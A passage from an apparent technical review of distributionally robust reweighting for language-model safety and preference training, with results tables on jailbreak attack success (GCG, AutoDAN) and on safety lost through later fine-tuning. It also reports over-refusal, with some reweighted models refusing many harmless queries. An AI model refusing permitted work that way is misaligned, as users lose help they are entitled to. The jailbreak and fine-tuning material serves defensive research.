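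The derivative of the objective with respect to λ equals ρ minus the KL divergence of the current weights from equal weights. Bisection in the re-solved version therefore sharpens the weights until that divergence reaches the radius ρ. If the divergence is still below ρ at λ = 0, bisection stops there and κ alone sets the temperature. Until the temperature falls to κ, the emphasis on hard examples doesn't fade as the losses shrink, as with any fixed radius.

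### Gains and costs

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. They sent the requests plainly, with human-written jailbreaks, and with two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. The table gives the average attack success rate over the four and the score on 40 simple harmless queries.

| Model and base method | Attack success: averaging | Learned λ | Re-solved λ | Harmless queries: averaging | Learned λ | Re-solved λ |
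|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 38.6% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.3% | 0% | – | 97.5% | 100% | – |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
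| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% | 0% | 4.5% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 3.1% | 1.3% | – | 90% | 100% | – |

Reweighting lowered attack success in 14 of the 16 comparisons. In the other two, averaging had already reduced it to zero. Reweighting worked best on Mistral-7B with CAPO, where the re-solved version more than halved attack success while barely worsening results on harmless queries. Attack success fell for all four kinds of attack, and for plain requests it fell from 67.5% to 32.5%.

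On Zephyr-7B, the same combination nearly halved attack success, but the score on harmless queries fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by only about 2 to 3 points, so the model had mostly become more likely to refuse rather than less capable. CAPO doesn't train on helpful data, which could counteract this. CAT does, and reweighting it didn't lower Zephyr's score on harmless queries. But on Llama-3-8B, the learned version of CAT eliminated successful attacks while the score on harmless queries fell to 65%, so helpful data isn't always enough.

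A model that refuses more of everything will also resist more attacks. To show that reweighting improved the trade-off on Zephyr, Zhang and colleagues would have needed an averaging run with equally low compliance, for example one that trained for longer. Hard examples also tend to have larger gradients, so reweighting may change the model more at each step. On Mistral, compliance barely changed, so more refusals can't explain the gain there, but larger steps might.

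The gains over CAT are harder to trust. Zhang and colleagues retrained CAT and also tested some of its publicly released models. On Llama-3-8B, the released model had an attack success rate of 1.25% and the retrained one had 6.25%. This 5-point difference between two trainings of the same method is larger than the gain from reweighting in seven of the eight comparisons with CAT. The comparison also favoured WARDEN because Zhang and colleagues tuned its radius and κ for each model but left the base methods at their standard settings.

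### How sharp should the weights be?

On Mistral-7B with CAPO, attack success was lowest at a radius of about 0.1 and rose again at larger radii. That radius allows only a mild shift of weight toward hard prompts. In the ten-prompt example from earlier, a KL ball of radius 0.1 gives the hardest prompt 24% of the weight, about half its share at a radius of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger radii make training depend on too few examples. The best radius varies, though. The researchers chose values between 0.05 and 0.8, and the largest were all for Llama models.

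How λ was set mattered even more. In a separate comparison on Mistral with CAPO, average attack success was 53.6% with λ fixed at 5, 36.9% with λ learned from a starting value of 5, and 20.6% with λ re-solved. Plain averaging gave 44.1%, so fixing λ at 5 was worse than not reweighting. This is surprising because a large λ should behave much like averaging.

The learned version's result is also hard to explain. The gradient for λ can't exceed the radius, 0.1, and the learning rate was 0.001, so the plain gradient steps in the paper's pseudocode would lower λ by at most 0.0001 per step. λ would need at least 10,000 steps to fall from 5 to 4. The learned version would then be almost the same as the fixed one, yet its attack success was 17 points lower. An optimizer that rescales gradients would move λ faster. If the paper didn't use one, much of that gap probably reflects variation between training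 runs, which would also make the other gaps less certain.

### Why weights may stop mattering

Weighting the training examples doesn't change the optimum for a model that can fit them all. It can still affect which of the many perfect fits the model reaches, but this effect can also disappear.

A linear classifier shows how. Let θ be its parameters, xᵢ an example and yᵢ its label, either 1 or −1. The loss is log(1 + exp(−yᵢ θ·xᵢ)). If some θ classifies every example correctly, scaling it up lowers the loss on all of them, so training keeps increasing the length of θ. Write θ = Ru, where R is the length and u the direction, and let mᵢ = yᵢ u·xᵢ be the margin, the distance from the example to the decision boundary. Once R is large, the weighted loss on example i is approximately

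$$q_i\,e^{-Rm_i}=e^{\log q_i-Rm_i}$$

The weight adds a constant, log qᵢ, to an exponent whose other term keeps growing, so the examples with the smallest margins eventually dominate, whatever their weights. The direction u then approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples, and this classifier doesn't depend on the weights.

For example, suppose one example has a margin of 1 and another has a margin of 1.5 but 256 times the weight. The heavily weighted example contributes more to the loss until R reaches about 11. At R = 20, the example with margin 1 contributes 86 times as much as the other. Because the gradients shrink as R grows, reaching even R = 11 takes tens of thousands of steps at a learning rate of 1.

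Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected early predictions, but for most ratios the effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes over the data. They also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases, and the weights again lost their effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained why this happens.

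DRO changes its weights during training, so a result for fixed weights doesn't automatically apply to it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the argument to changing weights. Their simplest case is linear regression with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only the proportions. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one solution reachable this way fits every example. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore ends at the same solution as averaging.

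Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide neural networks. They also showed that penalizing movement away from the starting parameters makes little difference unless the penalty is strong enough to raise the training error noticeably. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits, averaging, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same linear model. A weak penalty didn't change this, but one a hundred times stronger did.

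### Stopping before the model fits everything

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) show that results depend heavily on when training stops. They fine-tuned image models on photos of birds (Waterbirds) and celebrity faces (CelebA), and BERT on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In each dataset, a misleading cue worked for most examples but failed for a small group. The table gives each model's test accuracy on the group where it did worst.

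| Dataset | Full training: averaging | Full training: group DRO | Early stopping: averaging | Early stopping: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With full training, group DRO and averaging both fitted almost every training example, and group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. With early stopping, group DRO did much better than averaging on all three datasets. On images, part of this gap arose because early stopping hurt averaging, but group DRO with early stopping also beat the fully trained averaging models by 26 to 47 points. Its average accuracy was at most 3 points lower than that of averaging with early stopping. For BERT, early stopping was essential because stronger penalties on parameter size didn't help.

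Safety fine-tuning usually resembles the early-stopping case, because developers make only a few passes over the data. In WARDEN's runs, the training loss fell but kept spiking, partly because the attack finds new perturbations as the model changes, so the model never has a fixed set of examples to fit. Attackers that write new prompts have the same effect.

A KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point can also preserve the effect of weights, but only if the weights don't multiply the penalty too. Suppose the original model responds unsafely to some prompt half the time, a safe response earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe one 0, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.5. If the reward has weight w, the best model responds unsafely with probability 1/(1 + exp(w/β)), which is 12% at w = 1 and 0.25% at w = 3. If w also multiplies the penalty, it cancels, and the probability is 12%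 for every w.

CAPO is an example of the second kind. Its loss is the squared difference between a target and a measure of how much the model has come to prefer the safe response. The target acts as a penalty by limiting how far the model moves, and WARDEN's weights multiply the whole loss. A model that could reach the target on every example would end with zero loss under either averaging or reweighting. Any real gains from reweighting CAPO must therefore arise because training stops short of the targets or because examples compete for the same parameters.

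Low-rank updates train a few small matrices instead of the whole model, but they may still have enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly. Rank-16 updates to the attention matrices of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model contain about 17 million trainable parameters. For 5,000 prompts with target responses of 100 tokens each, that is more than 30 parameters per target token. A low rank therefore doesn't guarantee that the prompt weights will keep their effect through long training.

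Early stopping lets weights matter but doesn't ensure that they help. Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons on real tasks in which reweighting methods mostly failed to beat averaging, even with early stopping. They suggest collecting more data or starting from a better pretrained model. This fits DAT's finding that most of the improvement against natural requests came from a wider range of effective prompts.

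### When the loss is only right or wrong

Another argument applies even if the model can't fit the data. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu et al., 2016) considers a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The adversary can then raise the loss only by moving weight from correct answers to mistakes, so the worst-case loss depends only on the error rate. For CVaR, a model with error rate e has a worst-case loss of e/α, up to a maximum of 1. At α = 0.1, error rates of 2% and 3% give worst-case losses of 0.2 and 0.3. The model with the lower error rate has the lower worst-case loss unless both losses have reached 1, so DRO and averaging lead to the same choice of model.

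This affects how developers should measure the loss. Suppose again that one model always fails on 100 of 10,000 prompts, and another fails 1% of the time on every prompt. If a judge scores one response per prompt as harmful or safe, both models have about 100 failures, and CVaR at α = 0.01 is about 1 for both. If the loss is instead each prompt's true failure probability, CVaR is 1 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. A developer who wants to use DRO to find concentrated failures therefore needs many responses per prompt, or some other graded loss.

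Training normally uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which penalizes some mistakes more than others. But Hu, Niu and colleagues prove that, for models with a single numerical output, any solution DRO converges to is one that averaging could also converge to with a steeper loss, which grows faster as errors get larger. In classification, training with the steeper loss usually still aims for the lowest error rate on the training distribution, but it makes the model more sensitive to outliers. The proof doesn't cover a language model's full output, but the choice between refusing and complying is close to the single-output case.

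The experiments used linear classifiers and a KL ball of radius 0.5. In all 12 comparisons, DRO on individual examples had a higher error rate than averaging, though sometimes only slightly. It also rarely helped when the proportions of the classes changed. Letting the adversary reweight only whole groups worked much better. In a letter-recognition task, the worst-case error over shifts between classes was 36.6% with averaging, 34.7% with weights on individual examples and 22.5% with weights on classes. However, class weights raised the ordinary error rate from 14.3% to 19.3%.

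### Reweighting preferences and reasoning

Developers also use DRO when they train on preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or a reward model has chosen one and rejected the other. Let h measure how much training has increased the model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(βh), where σ is the logistic function and β is a positive constant, so it is high when training hasn't yet moved the model toward the chosen response.

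Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced the average DPO loss with its worst case over a KL ball or a Wasserstein ball, to better serve users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. They trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the preferences of one reward model and tested them on other objectives. Both robust versions outperformed ordinary DPO when the preferences shifted.

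For a simplified class of models, Xu and colleagues also prove that the error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs. The usual rate for averaging is n^(−1/2). If the error actually shrinks at the slower rate, halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times.

The preferred answer to a prompt can change even if the prompts don't get harder. *TPO* (2026) therefore separates shifts in preferences from shifts toward harder prompts, and allows an adversary to change preference labels, perturb prompt embeddings and reweight groups of examples. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment Under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead narrows the worst case. It uses classifiers to estimate how closely each example matches human preferences, and concentrates on the regions where the match is good. This could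 stop the adversary from putting weight on unrealistic examples, but only if the classifiers are reliable.

Mathematics gives a cleaner test, because answers are easy to check. In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems, giving more weight to the segments of each response with the highest loss. On MATH-500, whose problems are harder than most of the training problems, accuracy was 18.0% with averaging, 22.4% with chi-square weights and 18.8% with KL weights. On the easier GSM8K problems, the accuracies were 73.2%, 78.7% and 77.3%, in the same order. When they trained on GSM8K's own training problems instead, the accuracies were 80.2%, 79.8% and 80.1%, so reweighting helped only when the test differed from the training data.

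Jin and colleagues found that weighting whole responses instead of segments gave most of the gain on GSM8K, but raised accuracy on MATH-500 to only 18.6%. Prompt-level weights have a similar limitation, since they can't give extra weight to the few tokens that decide whether a response is harmful. Jin and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

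A developer can also sample more often from the data sources where the model does worst. In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026), this raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the worst source of reasoning problems from 14.7% to 16.5%, while average accuracy hardly changed (23.0% and 22.9%). Adaptive sampling doesn't always help, though, as a competing adaptive sampler did worse than uniform sampling, at 13.8%.

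### CVaR over a model's responses

Most experiments with CVaR in language-model fine-tuning apply it to the responses to each prompt, not to the prompts. For each prompt, the objective takes the mean reward of the worst fraction α of responses, then averages these means over all prompts. Every prompt keeps its original weight, even if the model often fails on it. These experiments therefore show whether training on the worst responses to each prompt improves them, but not whether hard prompts should get more weight.

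*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied this objective to GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. It began by training on all the responses so that the models would first learn the task, not just to avoid toxic text. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* later compared models trained with this method at different values of α. The results below are for Pythia-70M, a very small model. The harmlessness score comes from a model that rates harm, and the film-review score is the probability a classifier assigns to positive sentiment. Higher scores are better for both.

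| Responses used in training | Harmlessness: worst 20% | Harmlessness: worst 80% | Film reviews: worst 20% | Film reviews: worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

Training on the worst 10% greatly improved the harmlessness of the worst responses, with standard deviations between runs of only about 0.2. It also beat training on the worst 90% when the test covered the worst 80%, although that test was much closer to what the worst-90% model had trained for. One possible reason is that training included a KL penalty and the test scores didn't, so the model trained on the worst 10% may have moved further from its starting point. On film reviews, training on the worst 10% had the expected trade-off of improving the worst cases and lowering scores over the worst 80%, but the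 apparent drop was smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.25.

As with WARDEN, the results depended on how the method computes the tail. The models in the table learned from the lowest-reward responses in each sample. An alternative that learned the CVaR threshold with a second network did better in most comparisons at the same α. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) avoids choosing a single α by requiring the model's whole distribution of harm scores to be no worse than a reference model's at any level. It reports fewer safety violations than a method that limits only the average.

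Reweighting can't help if the sample contains no bad responses. If a model responds harmfully once in 1,000 attempts and training samples eight responses per prompt, a batch of 64 prompts contains no harmful response about 60% of the time, and such batches become more common as the model improves. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training a second model to find low-reward responses, then lowering the probability that the main model gives to them. The second model's target is the main model's distribution with exponentially more weight on low rewards, which is the worst-case distribution over responses within a KL ball around the main model's.

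Zhao and colleagues first tested their method on a small language model completing one prompt with two tokens, where they could calculate the exact probability of offensive output. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then stalled, while their method kept reducing it, with almost the same average reward. Their method needs about twice as many samples per step, but both methods used the same total number, so it did better with about half as many updates.

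## How should weight be divided among harm categories and data domains?

Many safety datasets label each prompt by type of harm, and some also label its language or source. Developers can use these labels for group DRO, in which the adversary weights whole groups of prompts and can't change the proportions within a group. This restriction made DRO much more effective in the letter-recognition experiment described above. It also limits the influence of any single odd prompt. In a group of 100, one mislabelled prompt with a loss of 10 raises the group's mean loss by only about 0.1. But the results then depend on how the developer draws the groups and on whether every group's loss can fall.

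### One update, step by step

Suppose there are m groups, and let L_g(θ) be the mean loss on group g. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups, including mixtures that consist of a single group, so

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\,L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because the adversary does best by putting all its weight on the group with the highest mean loss. An earlier algorithm picked out that group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm shifts the weights gradually:

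1. Measure the current model's mean loss on each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model, with each group's gradient multiplied by its new weight.

In practice, the losses come from a small sample of examples rather than whole groups. Suppose there are three harm categories, each starting with a third of the weight, and η is 0.5.

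| Category | Mean loss | exp(0.5 × loss) | Weight after one update | After ten updates at the same losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.2 | 1.11 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Fraud | 0.5 | 1.28 | 28% | 0.7% |
| Hacking | 1.5 | 2.12 | 47% | 99.2% |

These weights apply to whole groups. If hacking prompts make up 5% of the data, a weight of 47% means each hacking prompt counts 9.4 times as much as in average-loss training.

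The last column shows that the updates accumulate. After t updates, a group's weight is proportional to exp(η × the sum of its past losses). This is the KL formula from earlier, applied to each group's average past loss with a temperature of 1/(ηt). The temperature is 2 after one update and 0.2 after ten, so the weights grow more unequal as long as the losses stay apart. The weights also adjust slowly when a group's loss falls. If the hacking loss dropped to zero after the tenth update while the fraud loss stayed at 0.5, hacking would still have more weight than fraud for almost 20 more updates.

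Sagawa and colleagues found that the extra computation added less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. They also prove that, for convex losses and m groups, the error after T steps is at most of order m√(log m / T). Doubling the number of groups would therefore require more than four times as many steps to keep the same guarantee.

### Equal weights as an alternative

A simpler option is to give every group the same fixed weight. *DACE* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender together, does something similar in its supervised training set. It spreads ten attack styles roughly evenly within each risk category, for both harmful and harmless prompts. Fixed weights need no loss measurements and can't collapse onto one group, but groups can still end up with different losses because some are harder to learn.

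Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods on the three datasets from the previous section. They tuned regularization and stopping time separately for each method, so the numbers differ from the earlier ones. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Averaging | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
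| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, equal weights achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement. On MultiNLI, they did slightly worse than averaging. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal weights overemphasized the rare group there, which reduced accuracy on the others. Equal weights are therefore a strong baseline, and comparing group DRO only with averaging will probably overstate the value of adapting the weights.

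If the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights leads to the same model as DRO, but finding those weights means solving the DRO problem. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6. This solution is a compromise between the two points and doesn't minimize any weighted average of their losses, so any fixed weighting instead leads to a model that fits one point well and has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

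### Choosing the groups

Harm categories are an obvious way to group prompts because safety policies and test results often use them. Language is another candidate, since adversarially trained models can still fail on translated requests. But cross-entropy isn't directly comparable across languages. A model usually predicts text less well in a language it has seen less often, so the loss on a good refusal may be higher in Swahili than in English. The fraction of harmful responses would be a fairer way to compare languages. Data sources are the easiest to label, but one source may contain many kinds of prompt. Developers can also group prompts by how often the model currently fails on them, which requires no labels, but the groups then change during training.

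Groups can also consist of people. In preference training, different users may prefer different answers to the same prompt, and the majority's preferences dominate the average loss. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced the average DPO loss with the loss on the worst group. On global opinion survey data, this improved results for the worst-off groups and narrowed the gaps in loss between groups. They note that the groups could instead be topics, or helpful and harmful data, and warn that focusing on the worst group may reduce average performance. Their method is abbreviated GRPO but is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm with the same abbreviation.

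Rare groups also cause trouble for their algorithm, which draws examples in proportion to group size and then divides each loss by the group's share of the data to compensate. A group with 5% of the data appears in one draw out of 20, and its loss is multiplied by 20. With the step size and losses of the worked example, a single hacking prompt would multiply the hacking category's weight by e¹⁵, or more than 3 million, so the step size must be far smaller than in the version that measures every group at once.

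Finer groups make this worse. A developer who crossed 14 harm categories with 10 languages and 5 sources would have 700 groups, and 5,000 prompts would put only about 7 in each. Even if the model's true failure rate were 20% in every group, it would by chance fail on five or more of the seven prompts in about three groups. Group DRO would then move weight toward groups that are no harder than the rest.

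### When groups hide a weak subgroup

Coarse groups have the opposite problem. Suppose 90% of the fraud prompts have a loss of 0.1 and the other 10%, perhaps all in one unusual style, have a loss of 4.1. The mean is 0.5, as in the worked example. The hard fraud prompts have a much higher loss than the average hacking prompt, but they share a group weight of 28% with the easy ones and get only 2.8% of the total. If fraud makes up 35% of the data, averaging would give them 3.5%, so group DRO reduces the weight on the hardest prompts in the collection. CVaR over individual prompts would upweight them without group labels, but it would also upweight any mislabelled prompts with similar losses.

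Group DRO can help even when the groups only roughly match a model's weakness. In CelebA, models learn to associate blond hair with women and misclassify blond men. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their experiment with a label for lipstick in place of the one for gender, and added four labels that had little to do with the problem, such as glasses and smiling. Combined with hair colour, these labels made 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender label and 37.8% for training on average loss. This is encouraging for harm categories, which probably track a model's real weaknesses only roughly. But lipstick is a very good predictor of gender in photos of celebrities, and a harm category may be a much weaker predictor of whether a prompt uses role-play or a rare language.

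### Small and overlapping groups

A model can do well on a small group's training examples and still do badly on new ones. The smallest group in Waterbirds has only 56 photos. With strong regularization, group DRO's accuracy on that group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a correction to each group's loss before comparing groups:

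$$\max_{g}\ \Big\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a constant the developer tunes. At C = 2, the best setting tested on Waterbirds, the correction is 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. The small group must therefore reach a lower training loss before it stops gaining weight. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Doubling C to 4 overcorrected and made results worse for the larger groups. On CelebA, whose smallest group has 1,387 photos, the correction raised worst-group accuracy by only about 1 point.

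Many harmful requests belong to more than one category. A request for a phishing email, for example, concerns both fraud and hacking. If its loss counts fully in both, one hard prompt makes two categories look difficult. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) divides each example's contribution by the number of groups it belongs to. Suppose a batch has one prompt that is only about fraud, with a loss of 0.2, and one phishing request with a loss of 1.6. The average fraud loss is 0.9 without the correction. With it, the phishing request gets half the weight of the other prompt, and the average is 0.67.

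Fodeh and colleagues tested group DRO on a task far from safety, labeling and extracting passages from messages between patients and clinicians. They started from supervised fine-tuning and used nine groups, one for each type of communication. On Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, standard group DRO lowered the main accuracy score (F1, which combines precision and recall) by an average of 1.9 points. On a 70-billion-parameter model, it raised the score by 0.8 points. The drop may have come from small batches, since each training step on the smaller models used only three examples, too few to measure nine groups reliably.

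STaR-DRO keeps a running average of each group's loss, gives adversarial weight only to groups that are persistently hard, and limits how much weight any group can gain. It raised the score by 1.1 to 2.2 points on the three larger models and left it almost unchanged on the smallest.

The results for the 3-billion-parameter model also show that lower group losses don't guarantee better decisions. Standard group DRO reduced the average loss across groups from 0.328 to 0.301, but the score fell by 2.1 points. Cross-entropy covers every token of a response, and most tokens don't affect which label the model chooses. The same could happen with refusals, whose exact wording matters little.

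STaR-DRO is also designed to avoid taking weight away from easier groups. It converts the adversary's weights into multipliers that are never below 1. With the weights after one update in the worked example and a limit of 10, the multiplier would be about 3.7 for hacking and 1 for weapons and fraud. But the method then divides the total loss by the sum of the multipliers, so the easier groups still lose weight. With one example from each category, weapons and fraud would each get 17% of the weight instead of a third, a larger loss for the easier groups than under standard group DRO.

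### When a group's loss can't fall

Some groups have a high loss that training can't reduce. If the target refusals for hacking prompts vary widely in wording, no model can predict them closely, and the cross-entropy stays high. Annotators may also have disagreed about which hacking requests are harmful, leaving similar prompts with opposite targets.

Suppose the hacking loss can't go below 1.5, so the worst-group loss can't either. Within ten updates, hacking has over 99% of the weight, and training on it achieves nothing. Meanwhile, the weapons loss could rise from 0.2 to 1.4 without changing the objective, so group DRO also stops protecting the groups it could have improved.

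A penalty on unequal weights limits how far the adversary can shift weight towards one category. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) subtracts ν times the divergence between the group weights and equal weights from the adversary's objective. With KL divergence and ν = 1, the adversary's best weights in the worked example are 17% for weapons, 22% for fraud and 61% for hacking, however many updates it makes. Another option is to set a minimum weight for each category. If 30% of the total weight is always divided equally among three categories, each gets at least 10%. This would keep some training on a category such as weapons, where the model does well but failures would be severe.

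Cao and colleagues also prove a guarantee for group DRO when some labels in each group are arbitrarily wrong. It covers a single artificial neuron with squared loss, which is far simpler than a language model. Their algorithm finds parameters whose squared distance from the best ones is at most a constant times OPT, plus a small error, where OPT is the best neuron's loss on its worst group. One badly labelled group can make OPT large, which weakens the guarantee for every group. A penalty on the weights doesn't remove this dependence.

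### Measuring loss against a reference model

Another approach is to estimate how much the model could still reduce its loss on each group. This estimate, called excess loss, is the model's loss minus the loss of a reference model trained in the ordinary way. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used excess loss to choose how much text from each source to include in pretraining.

Suppose a reference model has losses of 0.1 on weapons, 0.2 on fraud and 1.45 on hacking. The excess losses are then 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05. After one update at a step size of 0.5, fraud has 36% of the weight and the other two categories have about 32% each. After ten updates at the same losses, fraud has 60%, weapons 22% and hacking 17%, so most of the weight now goes to the category with the most room for improvement.

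This depends on having a good reference model. A reference loss of 1.45 on hacking could mean that no model can do better, or that the reference model saw too few hacking prompts to learn from. The excess loss is 0.05 either way. In the second case, the method would neglect the category where the model most needs training. Safety developers are especially likely to have this problem, because a reference model trained on the same data is likely to have the same gaps. A later section covers a similar problem with excess loss on individual prompts.

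In DoReMi, Xie and colleagues first trained a 280-million-parameter reference model on the default mix of sources. They then trained a proxy model of the same size with group DRO on the excess losses, setting negative excess losses on individual tokens to zero. Finally, they averaged the group weights over the whole proxy run and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on data drawn in those proportions. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed for the large one.

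They tested this on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. The share of general web pages (Pile-CC) rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model predicted text from all 22 sources better than one trained on the default mix, even though many sources had lost weight. Its average accuracy on question-answering and similar tasks was 6.5 points higher, and it reached the default model's accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Weighting sources by the proxy's loss without subtracting the reference loss worked less well.

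These weights depend on the proxy model as well as the data. The 280-million-parameter proxy increased the weight of Pile-CC the most, while a 1-billion-parameter proxy increased OpenWebText the most. Both sets of weights improved the large model on all 22 sources, but the smaller proxy's weights helped more. The average loss per token was 1.64 with the default mix, 1.54 with the larger proxy's weights and 1.40 with the smaller proxy's. Xie and colleagues suggest that several sets of weights may work well, and that group DRO works less well in larger models. On another dataset with eight sources, one round of the method gave about the same accuracy as equal weights. A second round, which used the first round's weights to train the reference model, matched the accuracy of weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

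The 1-billion-parameter proxy had a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 sources. Yet when Xie and colleagues trained a new model of that size on data drawn according to the proxy's weights, it beat the ordinary model on 19 sources. They think the new model did better than the proxy because it drew more examples from the favoured sources, whereas the proxy multiplied losses by weights. The weights also kept changing while the proxy trained. A safety developer could likewise use group DRO on a small model to choose the mix of harm categories, then train the real model normally on that mix.

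### Balancing safety examples by how easily training erases them

Groups can also be based on how easily fine-tuning undoes safety training on a prompt, rather than on the prompt's content. When customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data, the model can lose some of its safety training, even if the data is harmless. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, found that this loss is much more likely on some safety examples than on others. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on three tasks, with 10% harmful examples mixed in, and checked which of the original safety prompts began to draw harmful responses. The affected prompts overlapped substantially between tasks, and they also overlapped when the share of harmful examples changed.

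This lets a developer identify fragile examples in advance. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, with 10% harmful data added. They put a safety example in the vulnerable group if the model ever responded harmfully to its prompt during this process, and in the other group if it never did. They then repeated the safety training with group DRO on the two groups, using the loss

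$$(1-\lambda)\,L_g(\theta)+\lambda\,L_g(\theta+\epsilon_g)$$

Here ε_g is a small change to the model's parameters in the direction that most increases the group's loss. It imitates the damage that later fine-tuning might do. λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns to refuse and then learns to keep refusing after its parameters change. At each step, the method draws one group at random according to the current weights. It divides that group's loss by the probability of drawing it, so that it doesn't underestimate groups it rarely draws.

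After customers' fine-tuning on four tasks, the share of harmful responses from Llama-2-7B averaged 24.8%, compared with 34.5% after ordinary safety training and 31.3% for the best of three other defences. Accuracy on the customers' tasks didn't fall. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the groups they had found on Llama, the share was again lower, at 22.1% compared with 33.1% for ordinary safety training.

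Their ablations on one task, sentiment classification, compare several ways to divide the weight.

| Safety training | Harmful responses after customer fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% |
| Full method without groups | 26.4% |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.3% |
| Other group only | 34.0% |
| Equal weight on both groups | 28.6% |
| Group DRO, with 10% of examples in the wrong group | 21.1% |
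| Group DRO | 20.0% |

The groups account for about half of the improvement over ordinary training. Putting a tenth of the examples in the wrong group made little difference, which is consistent with the CelebA experiment. Training only on the vulnerable examples worked much worse than training on both groups, so a developer shouldn't discard the examples that seem secure.

Fixed equal weights led to 8.6 points more harmful responses than group DRO, and did worse than having no groups. This is puzzling because Chen and colleagues expect group DRO's weights to approach equality as the model learns both groups equally well. If the weights did even out, group DRO's advantage must have come from how they changed during training. Otherwise, it may partly reflect chance differences between runs.

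### Grouping prompts by current success rate

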